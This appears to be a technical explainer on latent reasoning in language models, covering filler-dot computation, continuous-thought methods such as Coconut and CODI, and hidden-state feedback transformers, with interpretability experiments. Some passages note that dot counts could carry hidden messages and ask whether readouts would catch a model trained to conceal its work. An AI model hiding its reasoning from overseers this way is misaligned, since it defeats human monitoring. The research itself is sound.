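B, C and D match, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. To find this match with dots, a model can assign one dot to each pair. In one layer, the dot for B and C fetches both items and computes their sum, 97. In the next layer, it searches for 13, the item that would turn 97 into 00, and finds it at D. The other five dots do the same for their pairs at the same time. In a later layer, the model checks at the answer position whether any dot has found a match.

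A list of 12 items has 66 pairs to compare but needs no more layers than a list of four. Without filler dots, the model can make these comparisons only at the positions of the items and the answer. Theorists conjecture that these positions aren't enough for long lists, but they haven't proved it.

The researchers trained four-layer models with 34 million weights on 10 million examples. With lists of six items, the models learned the task with or without dots. With 12 items, the models with dots were right 100% of the time. Those without dots were right 66% of the time, which was close to guessing, even though they trained five times as long.

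To check that the model was using the dots to compute its answer, the researchers froze a model trained on 14-item lists with 184 dots and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, or about 110. This is roughly where one would expect the benefit to level off, since a list of 14 items has 91 pairs. A model trained on a version of the task easy enough to solve without dots needed only 2% of them.

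The models learned to use the dots only when half of their training examples contained dots and the other half contained written working that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. Each sum can be computed without the others, so the same method works at the dots. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy on 14-item lists stayed at about 71%, the same as with no dots. Eight of nine models trained on ordinary step-by-step working, in which each line depends on earlier lines, also failed to use the dots.

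In another of their tasks, the model must shift every digit and then count the pairs that add up to zero, but the input specifies the shift only at the end. The numbers come before the shift, so the attention mask prevents the model from using the shift at their positions. Repeating the numbers afterwards gave the model new positions where it could use the shift. It scored 93.6% with this filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% when it wrote out its working. A question at the end of a long document has the same structure, because the model has already processed the document when it reaches the question.

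### Gains without special training

By late 2025, some large models could use filler without being trained to. Greenblatt reported this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In a test cited by Brauer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had to answer questions that chain three facts, without writing out its reasoning. Counting to 300 first raised its accuracy from 18% to 34%. Greenblatt also found that repeating the question could serve as filler.

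Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models in 2026, using ten solved examples in the prompt and the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic with five to seven operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on the arithmetic but only one on multiplication, where it already scored 96%. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and none on arithmetic, and GLM-5 didn't improve on either. GPT-5.5 solved at least 98.5% of both kinds of problem without filler, so these tasks are too easy to show how filler affects the newest models.

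Tests like these have to stop models from writing out their reasoning. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to count before answering, it wrote out its reasoning in about 60% of its outputs. They prefilled "Answer:" after the numbers, which almost eliminated the problem.

The choice of filler matters too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested smaller open models and found that, for one model, periods worked best on general questions and line breaks worked best on science questions. Baherwani and colleagues found that using the names of animals or fruits as filler reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to zero. The score fell because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs, so the drop isn't evidence about how much the model can compute.

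Some gains may also come from side effects. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples. Counting as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model can't have used those positions to work on the question. The filler may have helped by changing how the model spread its attention, or by moving the answer to a later position.

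They also tried to strengthen the effect by training Qwen3-235B further. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made the model strongly favor certain fillers but gave it no lasting advantage from using them. Training on examples didn't work either. The larger models that benefit must have acquired the ability in some other way that nobody has identified.

### Following the values through the dots

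A gain in accuracy doesn't show whether a model used the filler tokens to work on the question or benefited from a side effect. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they answered questions with known intermediate values. The prompts contained five solved examples and asked for an immediate answer. The researchers kept only facts that the model usually stated correctly when asked directly, so most questions were hard because they required combining steps.

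| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts added | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

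The equations use meaningless names, so the model can't rely on remembered facts. One prompt sets bec to 50 and cad to twice bec minus 21, along with some irrelevant variables. The question is what twice cad minus 29 equals. The model has to compute 100, then 79, then 158 and finally 129. DeepSeek V3's 61 layers provide more than enough depth for these four operations, but the model often fails when it has only the question and the answer position to work with.

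Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the task with one fact, while scrambled sequences of numbers or letters gave about ten points less. Filler before the question didn't help. With two facts, filler corrected about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers but made others wrong, so the net gain was small.

Brauer and colleagues first examined attention in DeepSeek V3. At layer 40, without filler, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention went to the question, and most of the rest went to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, the question's share fell to 3 or 4%, while the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots, a pattern the researchers call a relay from question to filler to answer. Attention weights show where a position draws its values from, but not what those values contain.

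The researchers used the logit lens to find out what the hidden states at the filler tokens contain. A model's output matrix normally turns the top layer's hidden state into token scores. The logit lens applies that matrix to a hidden state from a lower layer to show which token already scores highest there. In the tungsten and carbon example, a hidden state that contained tungsten's atomic number might give "74" a high score.

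In sums of two facts, the first number appeared mostly at the beginning of the filler and the second further along. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In wrong answers, both numbers were usually still there but the total was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. With ten dots as filler, the total was among the two strongest numbers in 22% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 2% of its wrong ones.

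When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. With filler dots instead, the values were spread over many positions, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. Without filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers, but all at the answer position. The dots therefore seem to spread the computation of an ordinary single pass over more positions, as one would expect if results can't return to the first layer.

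### Transplanting the dots' cache entries

A value can be present without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues transplanted cache entries, as Lorup and G. and Lindsey had, but copied only those for the filler. Suppose one prompt asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), another asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107), and both contain the same row of dots. The researchers would leave the Mozart question in place, replace the dots' cache entries with those from the silicon run, and check whether 107 became more likely.

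The experiment covered 500 such pairs in DeepSeek V3. With 100 dots, the other run's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. It became the model's actual answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of those where the first run had been wrong and the other right. The effect grew with the number of dots.

The 13% is modest because the transplant leaves the original question in the cache, where the answer position can still use it directly. The answer position therefore has conflicting information about which fact to use. The change in ranking is stronger evidence, because there is no reason to expect that merely disrupting the model's computation would favour the particular answer from the other run.

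The result was similar for the equations, where the model had to compute the numbers. Across 409 pairs, the other run's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases and gave the other run's answer in 6%, so most of the changes were to a third number.

In the task with two facts, the location of a value mattered. The researchers used 50 dots and pairs of questions that differed only in the first fact. Transplanting all 53 positions of the filler region moved the other run's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting just the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the first number moved it up by 65. Transplanting the other 41 positions moved it by 12 and never made the model give the other run's answer. For the second number, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect.

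These experiments show that the model processes the question at the dot positions in these tasks. Baherwani and colleagues, who found that filler helped without access to the question, tested a different model on a different task. Filler can evidently help in more than one way, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is reasoning over the dots.

### Reading the hidden values

The logit lens works well when researchers know which number to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure for finding values they don't know in advance. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network, subtracts each token's average score across all questions and adds up what remains. It then gives the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which guesses, without seeing the question or the answer, what the first model was computing.

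In one list, the top tokens included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np". Boron has atomic number 5, and neptunium (Np) has atomic number 93. A reader who knows some chemistry can tell that the model was probably working with 5 and 93, even though the list also contains irrelevant tokens such as "Californ".

For questions that the models answered correctly, the best judge's top guesses included all the hidden values (one or two per question) 82% to 94% of the time. Without a judge, the hidden values were all among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. When the researchers gave the judge the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%.

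The judge's success depends partly on clues from the subject matter. On the sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, it found both numbers 82% of the time with the full list, but only 36% when the researchers removed everything except numbers. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it still found both 39% of the time, presumably because the name of an element can reveal its number. On the equations, which offer no such clues, the judge barely improved on the 82% that the token scores achieved alone.

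The method can find a number or a city because these have their own tokens, but a plan or an intention might not have one. The logit lens also misses anything stored in directions that don't affect the token scores, and it requires access to hidden states, which outsiders don't have for closed models. None of the models had an incentive to conceal its work, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether their method would succeed with a model trained to do so.

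### Dots that the model writes itself

In most of these tests, the researchers supplied the filler. Brauer and colleagues also tested whether a model could produce the filler itself before answering. They used Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 trained to reason in writing, gave it solved examples with filler, and told it not to reason in words. It followed the format in 71% of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

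Each dot the model writes goes back through the whole network as input. But the dots are all the same token, so they carry no intermediate result, unlike a written "79" in the example with bec and cad.

A row of dots can carry a message if the model chooses its length. Choosing between 0 and 50 dots gives the model 51 options, enough to encode about 5.7 bits that later steps could use. The researchers ruled this out in the experiment with Kimi K2.5 by fixing the number at 25 and excluding attempts with a different number.

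When the number of dots is fixed, the dots are the same for every question, so reading them alone reveals nothing about the answer. The cache entries at those positions vary with the question, and the transplants show that they influence the model's output. But the network computes these entries from the prompt, so, like the rest of the cache, they make information easier to use without adding any beyond what the text determines. A reader can't see this computation, but anyone with the weights, the prompt and the number of dots could repeat it.

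## Continuous thoughts: hidden states in place of tokens

With continuous thoughts, the program feeds the last layer's hidden state back into the first layer as the next input, in place of a token. The model can therefore reuse a result from its last layer without writing it out as text. A filler token such as a dot can't carry that result, because its input to the first layer is the same whatever the model has computed.

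### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known version, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A Coconut model switches between two modes. If h_t is the top-layer hidden state at position t, x_(t+1) is the token sampled from it and e looks up a token's embedding, then

language mode: input at position t + 1 = e(x_(t+1))

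latent mode: input at position t + 1 = h_t

Suppose a question takes up positions 1 to 9, and the program puts a marker at position 10 to open latent mode. If the model uses two thoughts, the hidden state h_10 becomes the input at position 11, and h_11 becomes the input at position 12. The program then puts a closing marker at position 13, and the model writes its answer as usual. Later positions can attend to the thoughts through the cache, just as they attend to tokens.

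A hidden state can serve as an input because it has as many numbers as an embedding. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that the method works better in models that use the same table to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. They think this is because top-layer hidden states in such models lie closer to the embeddings.

Unlike a filler dot, each continuous thought adds a full forward pass to the chain of operations. In GPT-2-small with six thoughts, the longest path from the question to the answer runs through 7 × 12 = 84 layers instead of 12.

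An ordinary model hasn't learned to use such inputs, so Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in stages on problems with written solutions. Suppose a solution has three steps: 5 × 4 = 20, 20 − 6 = 14 and 14 ÷ 2 = 7. The model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model learns to write the remaining two steps. By the last stage, six thoughts replace all three steps, and the model writes only the answer.

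Only the remaining text counts towards the loss, so the thoughts have no target of their own. Gradients from that loss flow back through the thoughts and push them towards whatever makes the text easier to predict. Training is slower because each thought depends on the one before. An example with six thoughts takes seven passes in sequence instead of one.

The stages were essential. A model that went straight to the last stage solved 14.4% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer directly.

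### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself under easier conditions. The same network does two tasks. As the teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and then the answer. As the student, it gets six continuous thoughts instead of the written reasoning. The training loss has three parts:

loss = α × teacher's loss + β × student's loss + γ × difference

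One part of the loss compares the student's hidden states with the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". It measures the distance between them at each layer, then averages over the layers. The teacher's hidden state at the colon draws on all the written steps, so the student has to reach a similar state using only its continuous thoughts. Without this part of the loss, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%.

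Shen and colleagues also left the last step out of the teacher's written reasoning. That step contains the answer, so the teacher could copy it, and the teacher's hidden state at the colon would then reflect the copying more than the reasoning. With the last step included, the student's accuracy was only 31.7%.

CODI scored 43.7%, close to the 44.1% that GPT-2 reached with written reasoning, and answered about 2.7 times as fast. The gap was wider with Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model with about a billion weights, which scored 55.6% with CODI and 61.6% with written reasoning.

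### Room for more than one token

Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 17 bits. The 1B model's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, which take up 32,768 bits in a 16-bit format, about 1,900 times as much. The network can't use all of this space, because many slightly different vectors have practically the same effect, but even a small part of it would hold far more information than one token. In their survey *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the limited capacity of text among the main reasons for computing with hidden vectors.

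A wider channel could matter most when a model has to choose between several next steps, because a hidden state could in principle represent all of them, while a sampled token commits the text to one.

Suppose a puzzle has seven places and five one-way roads: S to A, S to B, A to C, B to D, and E to F. The question is whether someone starting at S can reach D or F. A model that reasons in writing has to name A or B first. If it picks A, it gets to C, which has no road out, and has to go back.

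Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer can follow both roads at once. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

thought_c = (1 / √|V_c|) × Σ u_v

where V_c is the set of places within c steps of the start, |V_c| is the number of places in it, u_v is the embedding of place v, and the sum runs over that set. In the example, the thoughts are

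start: S

after one step: (S + A + B) / √3

after two steps: (S + A + B + C + D) / √5

The embeddings have length one and are at right angles to each other. The dot product of the last thought is therefore 1/√5, or about 0.45, with D and 0 with F, so the model answers D.

In the first of the two layers, attention copies the two ends of each road to a marker token that follows the road in the prompt. In the second, the current thought acts as the query and the starting points of the roads act as keys. For the thought (S + A + B) / √3, the roads from S, A and B each score 0.58, and the road from E scores 0. Attention then adds the far ends of the matching roads to the thought, which brings in C and D. It also adds a little of F, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The feed-forward part removes everything below a threshold and gives the remaining places equal weight.

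This construction needs one thought per step of the longest trip between two places. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the best method known for written reasoning needs a number of tokens that grows with the square of the number of places. With 100 places and trips of at most 10 steps, the construction needs 10 thoughts, while the written method needs on the order of 10,000 tokens. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open.

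The construction also requires a vector with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, because otherwise the embeddings can't all be at right angles to each other. Llama 3.2 1B uses vectors of 2,048 numbers for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Embeddings that are nearly at right angles might work for a few places at a time, but errors would build up in larger sets.

### Signs of search in trained models

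Trained models partly match the theory. Zhu and colleagues used Coconut's training stages to train a two-layer model on ProsQA, logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through a graph. It solved nearly all of them, while models that wrote out their reasoning solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with 12, where guessing would give 50%. Its continuous thoughts resembled the embeddings of reachable nodes more than those of other nodes, even though each training solution showed only one path.

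Hao and colleagues looked for signs of search in the 12-layer GPT-2 by making it write out the rest of its reasoning after one or two thoughts. In one puzzle, the most likely next word after the first thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After the second, it was "rorpus", which is on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. But every language model spreads its probability over several next words when it is uncertain, so the spread doesn't prove that the model is working on each branch.

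A better test removes only the feedback. Hao and colleagues did this by training GPT-2 in the same stages, but with pause tokens in place of the thoughts. Like dots, pause tokens feed no results back to the bottom layer.

| GPT-2 trained with | GSM8K (school mathematics) | ProsQA (graph puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Stages, but nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
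| Stages and pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Stages and continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |

In mathematics, feeding hidden states back into the model improves accuracy by 10 percentage points over pause tokens. On the graph puzzles it adds almost nothing, so the large advantage over written reasoning there must come from the staged training. The ProsQA puzzles need at most six steps, which GPT-2's 12 layers can probably complete in a single pass. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained has only two layers, which are probably too few, so the continuous thoughts may do more there. Their comparison doesn't show whether they do, because the other models in it didn't have the staged training.

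Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether the signs of search depend on feedback. They found the same signs in a model with pause tokens, whose predictions narrowed over successive positions towards places that led to the goal. A Coconut model whose training stages they partly shuffled showed the opposite trend, although it still had the feedback.

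Aswal and colleagues found a similar problem with arithmetic. Shen and colleagues had applied the logit lens to CODI's thoughts and looked for the correct intermediate results among the top five tokens. They found them in 97.1% of correctly answered problems with one intermediate result and 75.0% of those with three. But Aswal and colleagues recovered correct intermediate results even more often from the pause-token model than from CODI. A readable number at a thought position therefore doesn't show that the feedback produced it or that the model uses it.

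### Removing and restoring the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts from trained GPT-2 models. On the graph puzzles, Coconut's accuracy barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI's stayed at 80.0%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI.

Coconut fell to 7.7%, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a model trained on answers alone, so some of the drop must have come from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. The shuffled model rose from 30.8% to 39.1% without its thoughts. Its training had kept returning to earlier stages, so it probably went back to writing out its reasoning.

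A second experiment avoids this difficulty by leaving the thoughts in place. The researchers ran a model on a different problem, then replaced the hidden states at the thought positions with those from the original problem. On GSM8K, this brought back much of the original output in both Coconut and CODI, but on the graph puzzles it had no effect. This is the best evidence that continuous thoughts sometimes, but not always, carry the results of reasoning.

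Each thought on the graph puzzles was also almost a copy of the one before. The researchers could still change the answer by greatly amplifying the directions that affected the loss most, so the model could still respond to the thoughts. According to Aswal and colleagues, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, which tested Coconut and CODI in models of up to four billion weights, likewise found that some thoughts have much more influence than others.

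### Swapping and editing them

An earlier study of larger models, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), was more negative. Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 8 billion weights to use five continuous thoughts, then swapped the thoughts between questions. The swap changed 17.9% of Llama 3 8B's answers, and its accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written reasoning instead changed 52.8% of its answers and lowered its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. The other three models showed the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders.

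The thoughts had little chance to affect the answers in this test, though. The models had learned to use them on logic puzzles, but the test questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, where a model can often recall the answer without several steps of reasoning. Swapping in written reasoning from another question may also do more harm than swapping in continuous thoughts, because written reasoning can state the other question's answer outright.

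The same study found that Coconut models learn shortcuts. When the correct option was C in about 75% of the training questions, the share of wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to 70%. In another test, the researchers added passages hinting at the right answer to the training data. The model then scored nearly 100% with such passages, 13% without them and almost zero when they hinted at a wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to the latent thoughts, because the reliance on hints rose sharply once the thoughts replaced written steps. But the model also went through a second round of training on the same biased data at that point, which could have had the same effect on a model that reasons in writing.

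Chang and colleagues reach the most favourable conclusion. They trained a linear map to turn the thoughts into a model's hidden states at the end of each written step, and its outputs closely matched those states. They also changed an early thought slightly in the direction that made the correct answer more likely, which flipped 24.1% of the answers. Both results suggest that the thoughts contain something like reasoning steps and that the model responds to them.

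Their other results suggest that the model depends little on its thoughts. Removing all the thoughts flipped only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting the whole series from one problem into another flipped 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. The researchers nevertheless describe this as a transfer of the reasoning plan, because the transplants shifted the model towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time. Chance would give about 50% if a transplant can only shift the model towards that answer or away from it. A successful edit shows that the model can respond to a well-chosen change, but not that it normally depends on its thoughts.

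Most of these findings are consistent with one another if a model uses its continuous thoughts only when the problem requires them. Arithmetic with several dependent steps benefits from the extra depth. A short graph puzzle or an exam question may not, and training then creates no pressure to store anything useful in the vectors.

### Longer reasoning

GSM8K solutions are short, and the versions used for training in the results above often contain only equations. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) tested two training regimes on longer written reasoning. In the indirect regime, which includes Coconut and CODI, the written steps only guide the training, and the model develops its own vectors. In the direct regime, each vector is the average of the embeddings of a few consecutive tokens from the written reasoning, and the model learns to predict the tokens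 in the next group. The paper's own direct method, C-MTP, trains faster because it can process all the groups in parallel.

These are their results for Llama 3.2 1B, with CODI using six thoughts in the first two rows and ten in the last, and C-MTP averaging pairs of tokens:

| Training material and test | Average length of written reasoning | Written | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only, GSM8K | 27 tokens | 61.9% | 53.0% | 53.3% |
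| Full sentences, GSM8K | 70 tokens | 53.7% | 47.8% | 43.5% |
| A model's own solutions, MATH | 350 tokens | 23.8% | 9.9% | 7.4% |

On the harder competition problems in MATH, both methods were less than half as accurate as written reasoning. The gap was larger with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which scored 52.8% with written reasoning and at most 14.5% with either method. Giving CODI 20 thoughts instead of 10 lowered its score to 13.0%, so the problem wasn't simply too few steps.

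The earlier benchmark was also easier than it looked. Yerram and colleagues found that more than half of the GSM8K training problems reduce to only 100 structures. When they left some structures out of training, CODI solved just 13.8% of four-step problems with those structures, and C-MTP solved 24.0%.

As of July 2026, continuous thoughts had performed nearly as well as written reasoning only on problems with short written solutions. They did worst on long problems, where people most want extra reasoning. The models tested all have at most 1.5 billion weights, and larger ones might learn to use longer series of thoughts.

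### Thoughts without chance, and with it

Coconut and CODI make no random draw while producing their thoughts. If F is the network up to its top layer, then

thought 1 = F(prompt)

thought 2 = F(prompt, thought 1)

thought 3 = F(prompt, thought 1, thought 2)

and so on. Putting the first line into the second, and both into the third, leaves only the prompt on the right. The prompt, the weights and the number of steps therefore fix every thought, so a program can rebuild the thoughts as it can the cache, apart from small rounding differences. The thoughts add depth, and they take away the readable steps, but they add no information.

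Given the prompt, a continuous thought can take only one value, even if its vector has room for 32,768 bits. A sampled token has much less room, but it adds information because it is chosen partly at random. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, sampling one adds an average of about 1.2 bits that the prompt didn't determine, and the text records the result.

Shen and colleagues consider CODI's lack of randomness a weakness. With written reasoning, a program can sample several solutions to a problem and take the most common answer. CODI produces the same thoughts each time it runs on a problem, so repeating the run doesn't help.

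Some newer methods therefore sample the thoughts themselves. In *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), Zou, Huang and colleagues have the model compute an average μ and a spread σ for each number in the next thought. The program then draws a random number ε from the standard bell curve and sets

next thought = μ + σ × ε

If μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2 for one of these numbers, a draw of 1 gives 0.7 and a draw of −1 gives 0.3. The number of thoughts is also random, because the model computes a probability of stopping after each one. Training aims to give higher probability to series of thoughts that lead to better answers, and to shorter series.

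Two runs on the same question can now produce different thoughts and reach different answers, even though the text before the answer is identical. The prompt, the weights and the number of steps no longer determine what the model will do next, so the state has to include the sampled vectors or the random numbers used to sample them.

Zou and colleagues report that this method solved 37.1% of GSM8K problems with Llama 3.2 1B, using 3.3 thoughts on average, while written reasoning solved 15.7%. But written reasoning can score much higher, since Yerram and colleagues reached 61.9% with it on the same model and benchmark. The method also beat the other latent methods in the same tests, but those methods, such as CODI at 13.3%, scored far lower there than elsewhere.

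During generation, C-MTP introduces randomness by sampling a few tokens and averaging their embeddings to make the next vector. A program could save those tokens as a record of every draw in words, though the words might not form sentences that make sense. The corresponding record for Latent Thought Flow is a list of random numbers. Anyone with the prompt and the weights could use the numbers to rebuild the thoughts, but they would learn nothing about the reasoning from reading them.

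## Hidden states fed back alongside sampled tokens

A model that reasons in continuous thoughts writes nothing until it has finished them. A model with latent feedback samples a token at every step, combines it with the top-layer hidden state that produced it, and feeds the result to the first layer as its next input. People can read the sampled tokens but not the hidden states.

The idea dates back at least to 2020, when Fan and colleagues introduced the Feedback Transformer, in which each layer attends to a mixture of all the layers at earlier positions. It had to be trained one position at a time, which made large models impractical. In 2026, several groups trained similar designs on many positions at once. In May, *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) described a model that passes a hidden state from one of its upper layers to the next position. In August, Wang, Cai and colleagues tested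 another design on much longer training runs in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026).

### One step with feedback

Let h_(t−1) be the top-layer hidden state at the previous position and e_t the embedding of the token sampled from it. An ordinary transformer takes e_t as its next input. A full-bandwidth transformer takes

next input = (W_H h_(t−1)) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number.

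Suppose the text is "Fido is a", the vectors have only two numbers, and W_H h_(t−1) is (2, −1). If the model samples "dog" and σ(W_G e_t) is (0.9, 0.2), the next input is (1.8, −0.2). If it samples "cat" and σ(W_G e_t) is (0.3, 0.8), the next input is (0.6, −0.8). The hidden state is the same in both cases because the model computes it before sampling the token. The token acts as a gate that sets how much of each number gets through. After normalizing the result, the program runs it through the layers and adds keys and values to the cache as usual.

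Wang and colleagues used a gate because they feared a model given a plain sum of the two vectors would learn to ignore the hidden state. They found no sign of this in smaller tests, and sums worked about as well as the gate. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) uses a sum.

Feeding the hidden state back takes two extra matrix multiplications per token, which slowed generation by 2.3% in a test with one request at a time.

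### What the lower layers can use

In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. If (t′, ℓ′) stands for the hidden state at position t′ after layer ℓ′, with layer 0 as the input and L as the top layer, then layer ℓ at position t can draw on

without feedback: all (t′, ℓ′) with t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ

with feedback: all (t′, ℓ′) with t′ < t and 0 ≤ ℓ′ ≤ L

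In a 24-layer model, feeding back the hidden state raises the number of earlier states that can reach layer 3 at the fifth position from 4 × 3 = 12 to 4 × 25 = 100. The layer can't look up the 88 additional states individually, as attention does with cached entries, because they reach it only as part of the single vector fed back from the fourth position.

To test whether this vector contains useful information, Wang and colleagues gave the model short texts such as "required = 4" and "completed = 9", followed by lines that changed neither number and then "Status:". The final colon is the same in every text, so its embedding contains no information about whether the two numbers match. A probe on the input to the first layer had near-chance accuracy when that input was the plain embedding, and 99.6% accuracy when it included the previous position's hidden state. The model may not use this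 information, however.

In another test, the model had to track eight values while the text repeatedly overwrote them. Feedback at only the last position helped less as the number of overwrites grew. Feedback throughout the text worked best, which suggests that the loop can build up useful information over many steps.

### Training in several passes

Feedback makes training harder because the network can no longer process all positions at once. Wang and colleagues approximate the exact computation with a few parallel runs over the whole text:

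1. The first pass processes all positions in parallel, using plain embeddings.
2. The second pass moves the resulting top-layer states one position to the right, combines them with the embeddings and processes all positions again.
3. The third pass does the same with the states from the second.

In "Fido is a dog", the first pass computes the correct state for "Fido" because no earlier word feeds into it. The second pass feeds that state to "is", but it feeds "a" the state that the first pass computed at "is" without feedback. The third pass feeds "a" the corrected state. After k passes, the first k positions match the exact computation and later ones are approximations.

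Training adds the next-word loss from the first pass to the average loss from the later ones. Gradients flow from later passes into earlier ones, so the model learns to produce hidden states that are useful as feedback. Blocking these gradients considerably reduced the benefit.

Each extra pass takes about as long as the first, so the larger runs used ordinary training for the first 75% of the data and added passes only for the last 25%. In the later passes, the researchers left a random stretch at the start of each text without feedback. This prepared the model for ordinary use, where it reads a prompt in one pass without feedback and then generates with feedback.

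### Gains in accuracy and data

Wang and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. They report that these match or approach ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much data. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after instruction tuning, for the version that used the most computation. For the two coding tests, it gives the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

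| Test | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback on while generating | Feedback on for the prompt too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
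| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

The last three columns come from the same weights, so they must differ because of how the program ran the model. Turning feedback on improved the results in every test, and with it off the model did about as well as an ordinary one trained on the same data.

This approach saves data more than computation. Because of the extra passes, training this model took as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens.

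Feedback also shortened some written reasoning. Asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, a model without instruction tuning normally worked through the long division over several hundred tokens. With feedback, it wrote 137/500 = 0.274 almost at once and answered 4. This is consistent with the hidden state carrying intermediate results that the model would otherwise write down. The effect weakened after instruction tuning, or when the prompt contained solved examples. The researchers suspect that such examples teach the model to write out steps it no longer needs. On HumanEval, however, the median answer length rose with feedback from 96 tokens to 108.

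### Keeping the loop stable

Training covers only two or three passes, but a model may feed its state back thousands of times while writing an answer, so small errors could grow. To test for this, Wang and colleagues ran models trained on 200 billion tokens over fixed texts for far more passes than in training.

With 75% one-pass and 25% two-pass training, the loss and the hidden states became unstable when the model ran more passes than it was trained on. Replacing some of the two-pass training with three-pass training (3% of the total) solved the problem. The loss then stayed flat for 30 passes, and the model was still stable after 1,000.

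The researchers can't explain why three passes are enough, and the same recipe didn't produce a stable model at 400 billion tokens. Stability there required either a fourth pass in the last stage or three passes throughout the final quarter. But the 400-billion-token model trained with the original recipe solved more GSM8K problems with feedback (71.0%) than without it (67.9%), so instability in this test doesn't necessarily ruin the model's answers.

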